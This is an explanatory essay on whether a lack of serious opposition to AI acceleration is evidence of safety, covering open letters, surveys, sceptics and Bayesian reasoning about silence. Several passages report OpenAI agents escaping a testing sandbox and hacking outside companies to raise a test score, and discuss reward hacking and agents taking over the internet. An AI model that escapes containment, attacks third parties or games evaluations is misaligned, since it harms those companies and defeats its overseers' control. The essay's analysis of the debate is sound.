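# Whether a lack of serious opposition to AI acceleration is evidence that it is safe

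## The argument and what its terms mean

The argument from missing critics is an informal argument in the debate over how fast people should develop artificial intelligence (AI). Those who use it reason that if speeding AI up were very dangerous, serious thinkers would be opposing it in public, that hardly any do, and that the danger is therefore probably small. "Very dangerous" in this debate usually means a real chance of human extinction, or of people losing control of their future to machines for good. Alan Turing already expected machines to take control at some stage. Since then some computer scientists have worried about the prospect and others have called it science fiction. An onlooker without the training to judge between them will naturally look at who is worried. If she finds nobody, or nobody she respects, she has the makings of the argument:

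1. If AI acceleration were very risky, serious thinkers would oppose it publicly.
2. Few or no serious thinkers oppose it publicly.
3. So AI acceleration is probably not very risky.

If premise 1 had no exceptions, the conclusion would follow with certainty. But premise 1 surely has exceptions, since serious people can miss a danger or keep quiet about one, so their silence is at most partial evidence that acceleration is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the silence is if acceleration is safe than if it is not.

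In a comment on Roko's *Architects of Our Own Demise* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Carl Feynman listed objections he had heard over the years, including this argument. Feynman works in AI and has regarded superhuman machines as a threat since about 2003. People had asked him why none of the top people in his field agreed, reasoning that "Surely if this were a serious problem, they'd be all over it." He added that he no longer heard this objection much.

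He was replying to David Gould, a layman who made a more careful version of the argument. Gould was troubled that experts were split. He reasoned that if the evidence for the danger was good, there had to be some good reason why many experts remained unconvinced. Another commenter answered that there need be no such reason, because smart people quite commonly believe silly things for silly reasons. That comes close to denying premise 1. It also creates a problem for anyone worried about AI, because if experts are that unreliable, their alarm is no better as evidence than their silence.

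### Four grades of opposition

"AI acceleration" covers both the practice of building more capable AI as fast as possible and the policy of removing whatever slows that down, such as safety rules. People can pursue one without the other. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a September 2026 polemic against AI safety advocates, accuses the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI of this, saying that their companies raced ahead and that they now want outside monitors and an international regulator.

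Someone can also think advanced AI terribly dangerous and still want her own country to build it first, because she trusts the rivals less. So "opposing acceleration" needs spelling out. At least four attitudes pass under that name, and they run from mild to strict:

- granting that advanced AI carries a grave risk;
- wanting the means to slow down, such as inspectors or treaties, in case people need them;
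- wanting to slow down now;
- wanting a ban, either for good or until somebody can show that it is safe to go on.

Acknowledging that AI poses a risk commits a person to very little. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, both signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Both are well-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, and signing a letter in favour of safe AI did not make them opponents of acceleration.

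The strictest demands are to stop some or all AI development. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a halt to the development of AI models until safety has been properly discussed, which is a fairly modest condition for resuming. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* distinguishes a pause from a ban in its title. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants a worldwide, enforced moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary".

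A small change of wording can move a person a long way along this scale. Roko wanted people to stop developing AI, destroy the hardware and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, and not to restart until someone had produced a plan more thorough than any military plan in history. The post's subtitle was originally "We Should Stop Developing AI". It later became "We Should Stop Developing AI Carelessly", which almost anyone would agree with, and Roko added a note about having significantly changed position.

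Suppose a professor of machine learning, Ines Marten, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten. She has written several articles urging governments to set up inspections of the largest AI projects and to negotiate an agreement under which all the leading countries could halt together. She thinks halting today would be a mistake, because the inspections do not exist yet and the least scrupulous developers would carry on. She is an opponent of acceleration if that requires only granting a grave risk or wanting the means to slow down, but not if it requires wanting a slowdown now, let alone a ban. A group of a hundred people with her views would therefore contain a hundred opponents or none, depending on the definition.

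This matters because premise 1 is more plausible with the mild grade of opposition, and premise 2 with the strict grade. If acceleration were very risky, serious people would quite plausibly at least say that the risk was grave, but they might not demand a ban, since they might think one unworkable. Yet it is easier to defend the claim that hardly anyone serious demands a ban than the claim that hardly anyone serious grants a grave risk. Somebody who accepts premise 1 with the mild grade in mind and premise 2 with the strict grade in mind will find the argument much better than it is.

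Whether premise 2 was true in 2015 depends on what counts as serious opposition. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) listed eminent researchers who had spoken of extreme risk from superintelligent AI or of its arrival in the near future. He also reported that sceptics and believers alike rejected bans on AI research, and he agreed with them. So premise 2 was false that year if acknowledging the risk counts as serious opposition, and nearly true if only calling for a ban does.

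A single label can also hide the differences between grades of opposition. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* applies the label "AI Doomers" both to ideologues who would halt AI entirely and to executives who would "pace" it, and argues that both camps want the right people in charge. That may be a fair complaint about power, but a count of "AI Doomers" would not show how many want a ban.

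### Who counts as serious

A serious critic should be competent, meaning that she knows enough about the subject to judge it, and should have examined the arguments, meaning that she has worked through the case she accepts or rejects. Many people meet only one of these conditions. Alexander complained in 2015 about an expert who had dismissed the danger because smart computers "won't create their own goals", when anyone who had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, would know that this was exactly the problem. The opposite case is someone who has read all the arguments but has never built an AI system.

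Competence is hard to define here because nobody has yet built the AI in question. One commenter under Alexander's essay doubted that anyone can be an expert on intelligence while the word lacks a definition. If he is right, there are no competent judges, so the lack of objections from them is not evidence that acceleration is safe.

Even when people agree on who the experts are, a survey can miscount how many are worried by asking the wrong question. In 2016 Etzioni published a survey of AI researchers with a subtitle to the effect that few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the survey had never asked about a threat. Its only question was when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent of respondents chose "more than 25 years".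 Etzioni called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that they were not worried. One of them was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was very publicly worried, but whom Etzioni had in effect counted as unworried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm directly, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse, though "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

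Some people also raise the standard for serious opposition whenever somebody meets it. Alexander recalls that around 2007, the usual reply was that only random internet crackpots believed in AI risk. After Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced concern, the reply became that no real experts believed in it, and *Popular Science* told its readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried. In the comments, Alexander said he could accept people who distrust AI researchers as biased, or people who distrust outsiders as ignorant, but not people who do both, since that leaves nobody to trust. A commenter replied that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but someone who distrusts both groups can't treat a lack of critics as evidence of safety, because she wouldn't have treated any critic's warning as evidence of danger.

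The worst version of the argument dismisses critics as unserious because they oppose acceleration. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that LeCun described those who want drastic measures as a small number of well-funded "radicals", and that the researcher François Chollet described the people most certain of doom as eschatological cults. The Dossier writes of "supposed experts". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that treat warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign. Some of this may be true of some critics. Johnston grants that well-funded groups are promoting the message of AI risk and deserve scepticism, and their funding is a good reason to check their arguments more carefully.

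But if opposing acceleration is enough to show that a person is a radical, a cultist or a hireling, then Premise 2 is true by definition, however many critics there are. Premise 1 then fails, because serious thinkers would never oppose acceleration even if it were very risky, since anyone who opposed it would no longer count as serious. To avoid this problem, we need to decide who is competent and has done the reading before we find out which side they are on.

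### Low, unproven, or not worth the cost

People who argue from a lack of critics tend to shift between three conclusions: that the risk is low, that nobody has proved the risk, and that slowing down would do more harm than good.

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun suggested that the benefits of AI, like those of the printing press, are so overwhelming that society might want to live with the risks. He then said that current AI systems certainly carry no existential risk. The first claim weighs benefits against risks. The second is about the size of the risk, and covers only systems that existed when he spoke. LeCun recognised the difference between them, remarking that there is no trade-off for people who believe the risks are existential, but he thought that belief was a big jump.

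Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to critics who had told them that their work at the AI company Mechanize would destroy the world. Their argument supports the conclusion that the danger is unproven. If no observation could refute the story of doom, as they claim in their title, that is a serious defect in the theory, but it does not show how likely the danger is. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* rejects the rule that people should act on extreme risks only once they are 95 per cent sure of them. It recalls that many people heard Nate Silver's 29 per cent chance of a Trump victory as "probably won't win" and were shocked when Trump won. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent but knows of no knockdown argument for his scepticism. He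 concludes that people like him must allow that the other side might be right, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Whether slowing down is worth it is a separate question from how large the risk is. One reader of *The basic argument for AI safety* objected to the probability and, separately, to the conclusion drawn from it. A person might put the risk at one in ten and oppose a slowdown because she expects it to help the least careful developers. Another might put it at one in a thousand and favour a slowdown because he thinks a few years' delay would do little harm. The first person will be silent about acceleration or even support it, and anyone who takes her silence to mean that she also puts the risk at one in a thousand will be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

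"The risk is low" is ambiguous. *Munk AI debate* contrasts two speakers at a public debate who both denied an existential risk. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell denied that there was any in the foreseeable future, while LeCun suggested there was none because people will solve the problem. The essay compares this with fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread, but that is because of the work of a fire chief who thinks about little else. If AI is safe for the same kind of reason, its safety depends on people who worry about it and say so, and a real absence of critics would be a bad sign.

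### The mirror argument

A similar inference is popular on the other side. The argument is that if the case for AI risk were wrong, able people would have published good replies by now, and since they have not, the risk is probably high. One commenter on LessWrong granted that some intelligent people disagreed, but had the impression that there was "a shortage of intelligent disagreement". He thought most clever sceptics were refuting garbled versions of the case, and gave the psychologist Steven Pinker as an example. He made exceptions for the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, and allowed a small probability that the many unworried scientists had seen something he had missed.

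In reply, someone argued that neither was a real exception, because Hanson foresees a grim future and accepts it, while MacAskill thinks that the risk is real but alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) is easy. That may be right, but the commenter remembered MacAskill's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 3 per cent, and whether that counts as disagreement depends on the threshold one chooses, as it did with Ines Marten.

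Others have noticed a similar shortage. The person who posted *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* to LessWrong, an outsider's critique of the movement, strongly disagreed with many parts of it but could not easily recall a better one by an outsider. Barnett and his colleagues offer an innocent explanation for why good replies might be scarce. They wanted to engage with their critics but found no standard argument or single text to answer. Sceptics also complain that nobody listens to them. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* discusses the linguist Emily Bender's objection that the news treats industry insiders as authorities whether they promise wonders or doom, while it ignores critical voices or sets them apart as "sceptics".

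Pinker's exchange with Alexander also bears on the verdict that Pinker is unserious. In the autumn of 2026, Pinker set out four arguments against the doom scenarios. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called them "meaty" and undertook to answer them in turn, but also called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that takes most of an hour to read and opens by quoting one of the best-known extinction scenarios at length. He may be wrong on every point. But anyone who dismisses him as unserious because he still disagrees is making the mirror argument true by definition, which is the same trick as calling every opponent of acceleration a cultist.

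The two arguments can also conflict. A field where most people are busy with other things could easily have hardly any public opponents of acceleration and hardly any good published answers to the case for AI risk. The same inattention would then support a low estimate of the risk under one argument and a high estimate under the other.

Premise 2 is easier to check, by finding public critics who pass both tests and noting which grade of opposition each of them holds. Premise 1 can fail in several ways. People with doubts may keep them private or copy one another, and the person who would have made the strongest case may never have existed or may have gone into another line of work. If premise 1 is true, alarm should appear in academic journals and financial markets. Earlier technologies allow a more direct check, since people now know which of them were dangerous and can look up who objected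 at the time. Whether the conclusion follows from the premises is a separate question, which depends on when silence is evidence of anything and whether complete agreement should be more reassuring than agreement with a few dissenters.

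## Whether serious opposition is in fact absent

Premise 2 is that few or no serious thinkers publicly oppose AI acceleration. In 2015 one could defend it by counting only people who wanted to ban AI research as opponents. That defence no longer worked by December 2026, because leading researchers had publicly taken each of the four positions, from granting that AI poses a grave risk to wanting a ban. Very few of the people who build the most advanced systems, however, wanted a ban.

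### The letters and what their signers want

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Some of the supposed signatories denied any involvement, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, so raw signature counts may be unreliable. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the second statement but not the first, acknowledging a grave risk without asking for a slowdown.

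The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that more than 800 people had signed the statement on the day it came out. The AI Safety Newsletter later put the number at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Those two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did much of the work on which modern AI is based.

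Premise 2 is true only if serious critics are nearly absent, but the signatories include Hinton and Bengio, who are about as competent as anyone can be on a technology that does not exist yet. Most of the 50,000 signatories are not serious critics in the relevant sense. They include religious leaders and politicians, and nobody checked whether they had read the literature. The signatories are asking for a ban only on superintelligence, so someone could sign the statement and still want faster progress on AI that reads X-rays.

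In July 2026 people inside the companies joined in, with a milder request. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment. The agents had then hacked into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for slowing AI down if that ever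 became necessary, so signing committed a person only to wanting the means to slow down.

The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list had 1,134 entries on the first day, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count by company from the first evening, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed, or about 4 per cent of the three combined. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people in sales and recruitment, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

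These people don't agree with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Four signers from OpenAI illustrate the spread:

- Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".
- Micah Carroll thought that people might urgently want a slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban.
- Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.
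- Vie McCoy was against stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the whole text too soft. He said that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately, and the engineers would not begin their joint statement with how much the bridge could improve commuting. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's break-ins or the replacement of humanity, depending on who was reading. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was right, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signers. If so, the number of signers partly reflects how little they had to agree to, and the same population could produce a thousand signatures on a mild letter and fifty on a strict one.

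Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went a grade further that September and said that AI companies must slow down. He had two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. And he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

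1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He was explicit that none of this meant halting the training of new models.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He said nobody knew what to do with the extra time, because that year's models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His explanation is a problem for the argument that a lack of critics is evidence of safety, because anyone who inferred from his not calling for a slowdown in 2023 that he saw little danger would have been wrong. His position was much like that of Ines Marten, the imaginary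 professor who thinks the danger grave and a halt premature.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. That is a fair question, because wanting a ban but thinking it infeasible is quite different from not wanting one.

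*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Amodei's first essay, warned that AI systems might soon do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research faster, until years of progress fit into months. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. GovAI's summary of the paper attributes the speedup to added labor. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of a program at once.

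InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, describes the policy proposals and adds that the company employees signed in a personal capacity. The paper calls for auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting of how much research is automated, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, the power to interrupt dangerous experiments, and emergency plans. Most of these measures would provide the means to slow down, and a binding limit on growth would itself be a slowdown if imposed. The paper does not claim certainty that an intelligence explosion is coming, and it acknowledges that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could each prevent one. It evidently takes account of the case against its own warning, which is one of the two tests for a serious critic.

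Opposition kept growing in the autumn. In October, 463 experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter about containment, summarised in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They want developers to keep AI models with hacking skills off outside networks by default, an international body to set containment standards, and a register of failures that eventually becomes public. They did not ask for slower progress as such. But if acceleration includes removing safety rules that slow development, they oppose that part of it, since they want more such rules.

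In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and called on the industry to leave its default path. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Some other statements add many supporters but little expertise. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown and is led by online video makers with a claimed 300 million subscribers. Trade unions, religious groups and parents' organisations back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). These statements are evidence of public mood, which should matter to politicians, but they are weak evidence of whether people who understand AI are worried.

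### What surveys can add

An open letter records only the views of people who saw it and chose to sign it, while a survey can also reach researchers who would not volunteer an opinion.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers could stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that AI companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The statement leaves open how dangerous is sufficient, so even someone who expects no AI ever to be that dangerous could agree with it.

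A far larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found opinion more divided. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a one in ten chance to human extinction or something as bad. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about a third chose a slower rate than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one.

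In 2023, a large part of the field acknowledged a grave risk from AI, but only a minority wanted to slow down. The low response rate makes the exact figures doubtful, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The survey also took place nearly three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the split on speed may have changed since.

### The people who disagree

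AI acceleration has critics, but there are also sceptics who don't share their worries. Some of these sceptics are very accomplished, and their reasons differ.

Yann LeCun took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, and he did not sign the October letter. iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that he described the escapes from testing environments as engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat. Heute's *400 KI-Forscher fordern strenge Regulierung* similarly reports his view that individual companies failed and AI poses no fundamental risk.

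LeCun has a point. If a program gets out of a badly built enclosure, the obvious remedy is a better enclosure. The 463 signers agree with him about the immediate cause, which they called "insufficiently sandboxed environments". But they also asked for better alignment, because a well-aligned agent would not attack another company even if it could escape. LeCun's description explains how the agents got out but not why they acted as they did afterwards, which is what frightened people.

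Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of Mechanize, whose complaint that the story of doom is unfalsifiable was discussed earlier, make the most detailed case for going ahead. They argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that AI trained by current methods will develop alien desires and kill everyone in pursuit of them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce a creature that likes ice cream.

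Barnett and colleagues reply that the analogy with evolution is poor. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Engineers have much finer control over an AI because they train it by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all the numbers inside the system to improve its answers. Barnett and colleagues think a human upbringing is the better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it. They add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as a chatbot's antisemitism, is rare and resembles the bad behaviour of people.

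They also reject the idea that engineers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. There is a long middle range between an AI that can do nothing and one that can conquer the world. They place Microsoft in that range, since nobody can easily shut the company down and it can't easily take over the world. AI systems will pass through this range too, so people can find faults and correct them, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

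One reader of the essay objected that some dangers might not appear until a system is very capable. Nobody will catch an AI planning a deception before it is able to plan one, whichever side is right. Both sides can also cite the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test. In November 2025 Barnett and his colleagues had named reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) among the most plausible risks, so the attack was the kind of fault they expected, and it appeared while people could still respond. But it was much bigger than the cheating on coding tasks that Yudkowsky and Soares had cited. The attack seems to support the Mechanize view of what goes wrong, and to weaken the hope that faults will stay small while engineers correct them.

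Barnett and his colleagues favour speed. They are helping to build the technology and argue that it becomes safe through building and fixing. LeCun doubts the danger, and his remarks about the printing press suggest that he would go ahead in any case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that today's methods will produce human-level AI, yet he signed the 2023 pause letter. His scepticism therefore doesn't mean that he is happy with the pace.

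AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation in Berlin and Zurich, is hostile to the industry's power and unimpressed by talk of superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that people treat superintelligence as inevitable when whether to build it is a political choice. They think estimates of the chance of extinction are personal judgements presented as measurements. They also object that even a speculative 1 per cent chance, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any concern about the rights of people alive now. They want governments to deal with discrimination, working conditions and the power of large companies.

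Loi and his colleagues oppose acceleration in the sense of removing rules, and they have read the other side, so they count against premise 2. But their opposition is hardly evidence of an extinction risk, because they object for other reasons. If a hundred scholars opposed acceleration because of its effect on workers, an onlooker would learn something about that effect but almost nothing about extinction.

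Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Melanie Mitchell argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and dispute its premises. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT would explain both the money and the fear. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so readers may want to check the paper's reasoning. Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded, it would only be a reason to talk less about extinction, and the risk could still be real.

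### What a warning is worth

People seldom make sacrifices to say things they don't believe, so a warning is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. By that standard, the warnings from opponents of AI acceleration vary in strength.

Swoboda and colleagues recount that Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an employee of Anthropic and later resigned with a public warning. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks concern about AI safety went mainstream after that resignation, though he leaves open whether it was part of an orchestrated campaign. Both men could have stayed, and giving up a job at a leading AI company is expensive.

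Signing the July letter was less risky, at least for some. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed it, so their employees who signed after the endorsements were agreeing with their employer. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signers on the first day, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may dislike publicity, but others presumably thought that signing could harm them. If they were right, the people who signed by name were taking some risk.

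A warning is also stronger evidence when it comes from someone who had tended to disagree with it. Axios describes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as a leading proponent of AI acceleration. After the July attack he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and that OpenAI had paused its own training. His warning is more surprising than another from Soares, who has been giving them for years. It is still a weak commitment, since "may have to" leaves Altman free to do nothing.

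If Amodei is right about coordinated pacing, he was not offering to give up much in his essays. He wrote that it would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. In the September essay, the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let in outside evaluators. In November, Amodei added that the company had voluntarily taken some first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. By December, Mowshowitz judged that the AI companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in but were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they had trade secrets to protect.

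A common reason for ignoring the company leaders altogether is that their warnings are a form of advertising. A leader who says that his product could overwhelm civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Quartz commented that Amodei's essay of January 2026 "reads as a positioning statement". By September, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering, and Elon Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between these facts and the warnings. Musk's entire response to Amodei's plan was "Dario is right".

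Others suspect the leaders of wanting to shape regulation. Amodei wants governments to make rival companies match a commitment that Anthropic has already made. He also backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Open models, which anyone can download and run, compete with Anthropic's. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed a letter supporting them, published shortly before "Pacing the Frontier". Three days later, the company published its own position, which focused on misuse and authoritarian governments and said that it had never advocated a ban on open models.

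AlgorithmWatch makes a subtler version of the charge, arguing that extinction is a convenient worry for a company because it doesn't threaten profits in the meantime. The company keeps making money unless the AI escapes control, at which point money no longer matters. A company that worried publicly about its treatment of workers, by contrast, would have to spend money on them.

Self-interest alone does not explain Amodei's requests, though. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says that compliance should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would instead ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect firms that comply from lawsuits. Amodei was also working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, although he later founded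 a company whose reputation depends on those risks.

The objection also doesn't apply to the many critics who have no AI to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Professors can want attention and grants, but they have no company to take public. People who deny the danger have interests too. The founders of Mechanize could hardly continue their business if they lost the argument, but it would be unfair to dismiss their essay for that reason.

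A chief executive who is about to sell shares might say much the same things whether or not he was frightened, so his warnings should be given little weight. The warnings of Hinton, Bengio and Russell deserve much more, and they are enough on their own to make premise 2 hard to defend.

### Where opposition is still rare

Heads of government have shown little interest in slowing down. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, said in response to the October letter that the EU's AI Act already gives enough protection, iXBT reports. Lawmakers below that level are more divided. Apart from Ansari, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the leading companies in September, asking them to work together on pacing (New York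 State Assembly, 2026).

National security strategists tend to want the means to slow AI development without wanting a slowdown. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a plan for the approach to superintelligence published by RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. The plan recommends spending on AI safety and on technology for verifying agreements. Its aims include humanity's survival and securing America's advantage over its rivals. Because nobody knows how the next few years will go, it advises the government to keep every option open.

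Economists have mostly asked people to prepare. The law firm CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) summarises a July 2026 statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates. The signatories warned of a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and urged governments and businesses to prepare immediately. Someone could agree with all of this and still want AI to advance faster. The economist Anton Korinek is an exception, having co-written the September paper on an intelligence explosion, though he lists affiliations with both Anthropic and a university.

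Hardly anybody at the leading AI companies has publicly called for an immediate ban. Amodei rejects one, and Carroll said only that people might need one in the near future. About 96 per cent of the staff at the three largest employers had not signed even the mild July letter by its first evening, although many of them may not have seen it yet. The scarcity of people who want a ban is poor evidence that the work is safe. People who think nobody should build advanced AI are unlikely to take a job building it, or to keep one for long, so they would be scarce at these companies even if the work were very dangerous.

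## When silence counts as evidence

According to Premise 1, serious thinkers would publicly oppose AI acceleration if it were very risky. This is clearly false of staff at the leading AI companies, who would seldom call for a ban whether or not the work was safe. Silence is evidence about safety only if it is more likely in one of these cases than in the other, and how much more likely determines how far an onlooker should change her mind.

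### The likelihood ratio of silence

Bayes's rule is the standard way to calculate this. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, state it in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. To update on new evidence, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio. For silence about AI:

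odds of high risk after silence = odds of high risk before × P(silence if risky) / P(silence if safe)

If the ratio is below 1, silence is reassuring, and if it is above 1, silence is alarming. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds where they were. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody has seen it, but nobody would have seen it if it were there, so the failure to see it is no evidence either way. (There are other good reasons to doubt the teapot.)

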